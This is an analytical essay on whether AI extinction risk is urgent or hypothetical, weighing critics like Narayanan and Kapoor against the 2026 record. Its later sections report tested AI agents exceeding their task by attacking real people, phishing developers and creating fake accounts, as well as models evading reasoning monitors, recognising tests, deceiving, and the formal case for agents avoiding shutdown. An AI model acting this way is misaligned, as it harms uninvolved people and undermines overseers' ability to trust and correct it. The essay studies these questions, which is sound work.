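
Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied to the extinction statement on the day of its release. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Jeremy Howard works at fast.ai, which teaches and researches machine learning. They conceded that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made it more probable that a future system would wipe out humanity. They argued that this did not make avoiding extinction a global priority, because a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and other AI risks were more urgent.

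They also thought the signatories were worried about the wrong threat. A "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. Historically, the greatest risks from technology had come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and the industry leaders who signed were in the best position to do that.

Lazar and his co-authors then asked the signatories whether they believed that existing systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads among the signatories should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. If not, the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, and harms that people could reduce now should come first.

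That leaves out anyone who thinks the danger is some years off and that preparing for it will take as long. Nanda, for example, could decline both options. Lazar and his colleagues partly allowed for this position, since they endorsed the precautionary principle and "concrete steps" against risks that had not yet appeared. The disagreement was then about how much attention the distant risk should get. Lazar and his colleagues had also said that the industry's proposed regulations would cement its power. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the later name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, objected that licensing would also put the companies under government oversight.

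The question to the company heads has become harder to avoid. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a "real risk" that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as believing that AI can be built safely and adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is an answer to Lazar and his colleagues, though it leaves the company to judge whether AI can be built safely.

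The three also wanted to strengthen institutions that could reduce today's harms and adapt as people learned more, and to give a say to groups missing from the list of signatories. They asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted "god-like AI". Many of the signatories' supporters would be happy to put that question to a vote.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor used "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, that its effects on society will take decades, and that controlling it needs no drastic policy. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word did not mean minor.

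The decades come from the steps between a laboratory result and a changed economy: inventing a method, turning it into a product, and reorganising organisations around that product. Electric dynamos hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole factory. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could not let the cars learn by trial and error at full speed.

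Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power in their argument about catastrophe. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, which means giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will work as the main defence but are optimistic about limiting power. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and the computer security rule that a program should get only the access it needs.

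They applied this to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system has to prove itself on small tasks before people trust it with large ones.

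This works well against a stupid system and less well against one that behaves only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that leading models had already shown some deception, but called it "a mere engineering problem" and expected better AI to help catch it. The evidence since then is not reassuring. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

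Narayanan and Kapoor classed catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk. By this they now meant that its true probability might be zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, then measured its path more precisely and ruled the collision out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement will show that it cannot happen. This definition is more careful than the one implied in 2023, but astronomers did not ignore YR4 while its path was in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wanted more research to reduce the uncertainty, though they rejected numerical estimates of AI risk as having no sound basis.

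They favoured "resilience", which meant preparing society to absorb shocks through better cyber defences, early warning, protection for whistleblowers and competition among AI suppliers. They opposed "nonproliferation", or restricting powerful AI to a few actors, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if the restriction fails. They acknowledged that the two policies conflict. Open models spread defensive tools and prevent monopoly, but would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared, so they advised governments to be ready to change course in that case.

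They drew criticism from both sides. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of their theses, including the claims that control without alignment is enough and that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside. The education writer Audrey Watters, one of AI's social critics, rejected the word "normal" itself in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

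Unusually for this dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. The forecasting record is less clear-cut. When their essay appeared in spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ben Wilson reported in December 2026, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, a statistical tie. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human forecasters are already near the limit that chance imposes, so they should expect a tie. If the bots pull clearly ahead in 2027, the forecasting prediction will have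 failed.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and said they would spend less time on present harms and more on the medium-term future, though in 2023 they had complained that long-term worries drew attention from the present.

They continued to criticise companies' announcements. In May 2026 Google said its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied at AI as Normal Technology that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

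The same month they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's economic effects look normal so far but its dangers do not. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that slow adoption protects jobs but conceded that it does not hold back attackers, who have no organisation to rearrange. In 2025 they had stressed that AI tools often favour defenders. Now they warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They acknowledged that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, but still thought resilience was the better investment and blamed governments for neglecting it.

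A larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over more of that research gradually, and they thought regulators were right to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, but that he was not very worried about this.

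Narayanan went further in a note that September, arguing that people can stay in control while AI does more and more tasks, provided that someone still checks the process at enough points. He said this control could fail under "full" recursive self-improvement, a loop with no people in it, and that regulating the loop would be better than limiting computing power. He still disagreed with the people he used to criticise, holding that even a closed loop need not lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. But he now wanted governments to regulate something that happens during development, before deployment.

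Timelines therefore matter to him in a way they do not to Bender. If a particular event in a laboratory could end human control, it matters whether companies are two years from it or thirty. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation that November, and they want it to gather evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other things. They list alignment as one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses", with resilience at the centre.

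### The claims of 2023 against the record

**Disinformation.** Kapoor and Narayanan were right that distribution is the hard part. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reported that the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. Some of the Russian campaign's claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but its operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America with local staff. Anyone with enough money can buy distribution, however, and political campaigns now use the technology prominently. By one count that Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in that month's American midterm elections.

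Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's finding that US unemployment was below 5% in spring 2026 and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. That fits their expectation of slow change. But their suspicion that the pause letter exaggerated what the models could do has held up poorly. Narayanan himself wrote in September 2026 that many companies now have AI write practically all their code, though they still need engineers.

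Researchers later demonstrated attacks on AI assistants much like those Kapoor and Narayanan had described. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a test environment. In 2025 the firm Aim Security showed that a single email, which nobody had to click on, could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a company's data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw.

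Narayanan and Kapoor were less right to add that security did not depend on more capable models. In October 2026, according to The Next Web, researchers using OpenAI's and Google's models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK had found no mass attacks by 26 October. Defenders found the flaws first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped, but the emergency resulted from a leap in the models' capability.

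The distinction between a "real" security hole and a "speculative" loss of control has also become less clear. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, but no outside attacker had hijacked it. The institute found no harm.

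In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that model size was no longer the main source of progress, and that new capabilities would come mainly from connecting models to one another and to thousands of apps. The first claim has held up fairly well. A few dozen cooperating agents built Google's operating system, and training that rewards correct answers has added a great deal. But the models themselves kept improving. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 came mostly from single prompts, not from connecting models to apps. In November, the evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's base models had got better at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Size alone cannot explain that, because the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor later used AI as Normal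 Technology to criticise others for changing their minds about scaling on "almost no new information", but the same caution was warranted when they made their own claim in 2023.

Keeping a released capability from spreading has proved as hard as these sceptics said. Openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, and many American companies build on Chinese models. Some people who take catastrophic misuse seriously agree, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She accepts that terrorists might use advanced AI to kill thousands or millions, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she argues against restricting access.

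The pause letter had called for a halt to training *more* powerful systems, and a small model running on a MacBook is little evidence of whether that is possible. Copying a model takes little computing power, but training the next leading one takes enormous numbers of chips. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Chips are harder to control than uranium, but limited access to them does slow developers down. That November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, partly because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

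Nobody has yet shown that governments could use this bottleneck to slow the leaders as well. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, and asks the American government to help develop them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder and prefers "pacing", which means choosing the speed of development, but complains that no one knows what that would involve. Larsen and Dean (2026) make one concrete proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year, which they think is most likely too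 short to prevent an AI takeover.

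## Whether a nearer date makes extinction risk less hypothetical

A one-year delay matters far more if dangerous systems are close than if they are a century away. But critics who call extinction from AI "hypothetical" rarely mean that it is far off, so a nearer date may not address their objection.

Critics who call extinction from AI hypothetical use the word in three ways. Some mean that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Others mean that the mechanism is conjecture, because nobody has shown that a very capable machine would turn on people, or that it would win if it did. Still others mean that nobody can justify a probability, so a figure such as 10% is only a guess. Extinction from AI is hypothetical in all three ways, while some other dangers are hypothetical in only one or two. Humanity has never suffered a large asteroid impact, but physicists understand what one would do and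 astronomers can estimate the odds. An all-out nuclear war has never happened either, and nobody can state its yearly probability with confidence, but everyone knows how it would kill people.

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2050 does not directly make extinction risk less hypothetical. Under either forecast, people have no previous case of human extinction to learn from, and never will. An earlier date also does not explain why or how a machine would kill people. Scott Alexander started from a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2052. Complete certainty about that arrival would only double the figure, and the chance that AGI then kills everyone would be as hard to estimate as before.

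### What a shorter timeline does change

A nearer date does affect how long preparation can wait. Suppose safeguards against a dangerous AI system take ten years to build, including research, legislation and the training of inspectors. If the system is thirty years away, governments can study the question for twenty years and still finish in time. If it is eight years away, they are already two years late, even though the danger is no more probable than in the first case. Being late could also make catastrophe more likely once the system arrives, so a short timeline can raise the risk indirectly.

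In May 2023, Lazar and colleagues asked whether extinction from AI was urgent, comparing it with a pandemic that was still under way, a war in Ukraine that had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change that had very likely begun. If extinction from AI is a danger at all, it is harder to put behind these if it might arrive in 2030 than if it has no date.

The date also affects how soon evidence can arrive. If dangerous systems are five years away, their weaker predecessors exist now or soon will, and people can test them. If they are fifty years away, today's systems may be too different for tests to provide evidence about them. Forecasts of a near date are therefore easier to refute. Someone who in 2025 expected a catastrophe in 2027 should also have expected warning signs by then, while someone who expected it in 2060 had no reason to expect them so soon.

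### The case that nobody had seen any sign of it

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". Their main complaints were political. In a passage that the AI Now Institute republished, they wrote that doomsday talk spurs nations to compete over AI, helps technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. But they also warned there that a race to build military AI was increasing the risk of "catastrophic conflict". No such war has happened, so the editors were worried about a disaster nobody had observed, presumably because they understood how it would come about.

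An article in The Conversation called superhuman AI "an even more speculative concept than general AI" and argued that people can no more understand such an intelligence than an ant can understand theirs. That is a poor reason for reassurance, because people who cannot understand an intelligence also cannot rule out that it would be dangerous.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, from Google and two Montreal universities, asked what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat rather than a purely hypothetical one. They assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive, then looked at how species have driven one another extinct. They found that species have done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, and by changing the environment,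 and that superior intelligence was not the key factor. In the Late Devonian, for example, the spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were likely more intelligent than plants.

Richards and colleagues argued that AI could not yet take any of these routes:

- **Resources.** People supply AI with its energy, chips and maintenance. A machine might find people superfluous once mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without them, but until then it would need people as people need the plants that make oxygen.
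- **Hunting.** An AI could kill large numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would first have to build such weapons, and they would be dangerous even with an unintelligent AI in charge.
- **Environment.** People decide how much power AI uses and how many data centres to build.

The authors called the steps along these routes "checkpoints", where people would see the danger growing and could intervene. They foresaw the objection that a clever machine might manipulate people into doing the building for it. In response, they proposed working on the manipulation that already happens, often directed by human scammers, much as companies train staff to recognise phishing emails.

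This is a strong version of the critics' case, because the four stated in advance what would make them take the danger more seriously. But the argument from dependence is weaker than it looks, because a machine that needs some people to maintain it does not need eight billion. Checkpoints also help only if someone is prepared to stop at them, and companies profit from automating each step. Richards and colleagues also thought that people should forecast AI's near-term development, but that planning around distant forecasts is impractical because the unknowns "grow exponentially". By that reasoning, a credible forecast of a dangerous system within five years would deserve more planning than a forecast for 2070.

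In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) responded to the scenario *AI 2027* and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that both rely on a chain of events that the mathematician I. J. Good began to describe in 1965, in which a machine improves itself in a runaway loop, becomes superintelligent and proves lethally misaligned. He ranked risks by evidence, calling job losses, biased output and concentrated power "observable" and misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement "speculative". For the current impact of each speculative risk, he entered "None observed".

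El Louadi's table puts misaligned superintelligence "5-10+ years" away, so distance in time was not his objection. He argued that sixty years without any of the required phenomena should make people more sceptical, and he called this a Bayesian update, meaning a revision of a probability in the light of evidence. The size of the revision depends on how likely a sign would have been by 2025 if the danger were real. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief in the danger, and thinks there was an even chance that a real danger would have shown itself by then. If there is no danger, there is nothing to see. The revised belief is:

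(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5%

If a real danger had only a one-in-ten chance of showing itself by 2025, its absence so far would lower a 10% belief in it only to about 9%. Most of the sixty years before 2025 provide almost no evidence against the danger, because few people expected the computers of 1985 to redesign themselves.

El Louadi's two graphs are weaker evidence than he thought. The first is supposed to show that progress was smooth, with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line labelled "observed" from the growth in computing power, using a published scaling law. The line could bend only if that growth did, so it could not have shown an AI improving itself through better methods. The second graph shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.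 Gains must shrink as scores approach 100%. Even the "observable" half of his table includes a forecast, that more than 300 million jobs are at risk.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that the editors of *Nature* had overlooked a basic rule of safety. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to them within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. Price (2023) then developed the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

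Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on its booster rockets, warned that cold weather might make them fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. Price also borrowed the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that sensible institutions set the burden of proof according to how bad a mistake would be. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be well, because sending a heart attack victim home is much worse.

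Price used commercial aviation to show how little risk to the whole species should be acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He offered this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even a one in ten thousand chance of extinction from AI would be a thousand times above that limit. Richards and colleagues thought extinction "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility", and they probably did not mean less than one in ten million.

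The argument fully answers the complaint that extinction from AI has never happened. A safety engineer who could warn only of accidents that had already occurred would not be much use. On missing probabilities, Price reasonably replied that Challenger's engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed estimates. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the rate at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far closer.

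The rule helps least with the complaint that the mechanism is conjecture. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that worried them and could explain how it would fail. Price conceded that nobody has that kind of knowledge of AGI, which does not exist yet. He relied instead on the standing of scientists such as Stuart Russell, and acknowledged major figures on both sides.

Price considered the objection to the rule known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count whenever the harm is big enough, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough harm. Richards and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the far-future argument, in which an infinite harm stays infinite however small its probability. Price answered that the probabilities people were claiming for AI were "very far from tiny". He was right about what people were claiming, but his answer makes his case depend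 on the numbers that critics reject.

People who count only those now alive can answer this objection better than longtermists can. The harm they count is limited to eight billion deaths, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, and nobody would pay much to avoid that. If 10^30 future people also count, the same chance amounts to 10^18 expected lives lost. The near-term case therefore works only if the probability of extinction is not tiny. Richards and colleagues were addressing longtermists when they posed the question as one of "a duty to future generations".

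The rule also justifies too much if it covers drastic action as well as attention. Richards and colleagues asked why people who find the danger plausible don't want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. Price never said that they should. His bar was for taking a danger seriously, and a ban on research would itself do a lot of harm, perhaps including deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Governments spend little on stopping asteroids, the essay's own example, but they do pay astronomers to look for them, which is how a low bar should work for an improbable disaster. Richards and colleagues accepted that some research on extinction from AI was worthwhile and denied only that it should be a global priority. Price's rule cannot settle that, because a ranking depends on how probable the danger is and on what else needs money.

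### What the tests of 2026 found

Critics had asked for evidence, and some emerged in 2026. On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents under test (systems that take actions on a computer) had directed "sustained, unsanctioned action" at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project, although no human had told it to attack anyone outside the test.

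Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as a standard security exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. The Record reported that Mythos 5 had also sent phishing emails to real developers. Axios reported 19 attempts to hack outsiders across all the models involved. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but called the episode "a serious incident".

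The model's reasoning is more troubling than the number of attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar but weaker results in other companies' models. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

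The tests do not show how often such things happen in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, switched off some safety filters and, according to Axios, never told them to stay offline. In August its researchers were still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, and they asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". Better test design might prevent a model from mistaking real people for characters in an exercise. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad conduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. Their finding supports this, because an agent that reaches a convenient conclusion on bad grounds during a test might do the same in ordinary use.

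*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading models that spring for signs that they would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

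OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, included six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct by the company's models over the previous six months. Twelve days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The model was also meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch, which counts against the view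 of some critics that any alarming announcement from an AI company is advertising.

### El Louadi's claims a year later

El Louadi had written that false statements by models came from over-confident pattern completion, not deliberate deception. That still fairly describes a chatbot that invents a reference, but not a model that creates fake people to put pressure on a real one. He also thought models defer too much to human cues, the opposite of the cold pursuit of goals that theorists of extinction had predicted. That view does not fit agents that ignore the limits of their task. He had claimed, without citing a source, that rates of catastrophic failure fell "by orders of magnitude year after year". Whatever the earlier trend, OpenAI then trained a more capable model whose conduct it judged too poor to release. It does count in his favour that the company's tests caught the problem before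 release.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 refuted his description of current models as narrow. He had acknowledged that progress might accelerate after 2025, and METR calculated that it did, at least in how well OpenAI's base models predict text.

He was right that nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence, but nobody has observed any superintelligence. The absence of recursive self-improvement was a stronger objection in 2025 than it is now, when employees of the leading companies write that those companies may be close to automating AI research. Even so, a self-improvement loop with no people in it was still only a prospect when Narayanan wrote about it in September 2026. Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, two of the three links in the chain, are therefore still missing. Cases of the third, misalignment, have now been documented, though none was lethal.

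### From misconduct to catastrophe

The most careful recent criticism of that link is the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which appeared in June, before AISI's incident. It examines an argument by Joseph Carlsmith that Neel Nanda had drawn on in 2022. Carlsmith held that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, that agents with the wrong aims will be easier to build than agents with the right ones, and that some of these will seek power until humanity has permanently lost control. The argument relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all want it.

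Thorstad pointed out that "power would help an agent reach its goals" is a much weaker claim than "the agent will pursue power", and that neither shows that it would pursue power as far as the permanent subjugation of humanity. He wrote that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Misaligned goals would not necessarily lead a system to subjugate humanity either, since one that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the system cares far too little about people's loss of control, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs that concern.

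Researchers have tried to fill the gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines an agent's power in a given situation *s* roughly as:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the expected value of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most the agent can gain in total from *s* onwards, R(s) is what it gets for being in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The expectation is an average over the goals the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options usually give an agent more power in this sense, and that for most goals it is best to keep options open. For example, an agent might be able either to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or to enter a room that leads to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is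 in the room. Shutting down closes off every other option, so for most goals it is better to avoid it.

Thorstad accepted the proof but doubted what people infer from it. "Power" in the formula means only that an agent is well placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. The counting argument also leads to absurd results. If designers replaced the single shutdown outcome with many harmless ones that the agent could never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep, the theorem would imply that agents tend to choose counting sheep. His main objection is that nobody trains an AI by choosing its values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but it is not by chance that Thorstad would rather help her.

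He also argued that modern systems understand instructions far better than the simple programs in the standard examples, such as one that was meant to water tomatoes but learned to put a bucket over its head so that it would no longer see them. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

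The experiments on Mythos 5 undermine this part of his argument. That model also gave sensible answers when researchers asked whether an attack would harm real people, and then it often attacked anyway. A model's answers about a hypothetical case are therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a long task. Thorstad's broader claim that better understanding makes bad generalisation less likely may still be true on average, but Mythos 5 was far more capable than GPT-4o.

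His central point stands, because the misconduct fell far short of what the argument for extinction risk needs. From what AISI and Anthropic describe, Mythos 5 attacked while trying to finish a security exercise. In Thorstad's terms, it gave too little weight to the interests of strangers, which is a real form of misalignment, but there is no sign that it was seeking lasting control over anyone. Similarly, a burglar who breaks into an office to win a bet has shown that he will harm people for a trivial goal, but not that he would or could overthrow the government.

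The same kind of sum that limited El Louadi's argument limits this evidence. Suppose again that someone starts with a 10% belief that AGI would kill everyone, and thinks misconduct like that of 2026 was 90% likely if so. Careless systems would also misbehave in a world where people could always stop them, so say 60% likely if not. The revised belief is:

(0.10 × 0.9) ÷ (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

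These inputs are illustrative, and a reader who thinks the misconduct equally likely in both worlds has no reason to change their estimate. The tests do rule out the comforting view that highly capable models will reliably respect other people's interests because they understand those interests. They make part of the conjectured mechanism observable, but they do not provide a defensible probability.

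The rest of the mechanism would need different evidence, such as a model that kept gathering money, access or influence after finishing its task, or resisted people who tried to stop it, across many settings where it had no reason to think it was being tested. Researchers can look for this now, which they could not do if systems this capable were not arriving until 2045. But they need models that do not recognise the test, and the dispute between AISI and Anthropic over the newer Claude models is partly about whether researchers still have such models.

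## Whether the timeline forecasts were hype and extrapolation

Hype and extrapolation are different faults. Hype exaggerates a forecast for money, attention or a cause, so its errors should favor that goal, while extrapolation extends a past trend and can err in either direction. The best-known forecasts of 2020 to 2023 were extrapolations or opinion polls, published with enough detail about how they were made for outsiders to find the mistakes.

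### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. She asked readers not to share its charts on social media, because the report might contain errors and did not represent the institutional view of her employer, Open Philanthropy. Someone trying to create hype would be unlikely to make that request. Open Philanthropy did have a stake in the forecast, though, since it probably supplied most of the money in AI safety, as Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

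Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra assumed computation is the main bottleneck to transformative AI. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 of them. If a transformative model needs some larger number, and the number a laboratory can afford grows steadily, one can calculate when such a model will arrive.

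Nobody knew the larger number, so Cotra borrowed estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was a human upbringing. A brain performs something like 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow up and learn a profession:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

That is only ten times what GPT-3 took. Cotra gave this anchor little weight, because neural networks learn far less efficiently than children do. The highest anchor was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, more than 10^40 operations. She gave the most weight to the anchors in between, in which engineers train a network about as large as a brain. The computation this takes depends on how long each practice task lasts. A network that can learn from tasks of a few seconds needs relatively little, while one that must attempt a year's work before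 anyone can tell whether it succeeded needs an enormous amount. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks. She spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that none of them was high enough.

Next she projected how much computation developers could buy, based on how much companies would spend, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast researchers would find algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth in "effective" computation. She then estimated, for each future year, the chance that developers could by then afford the computation required. The result was roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, as Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Alexander's dates of 2031 and 2052 came from the same model.

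### The number that spoiled the date

Early critics mostly attacked the anchors. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach, in which Cotra spread her credence over anchors that could not all be right. The choice of anchors was also arbitrary, since nobody can show that a machine needs as much computation as a brain, let alone as much as all the worms that have ever lived.

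Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) revisited the model and found that the choice of anchors mattered less than people had thought, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast date.

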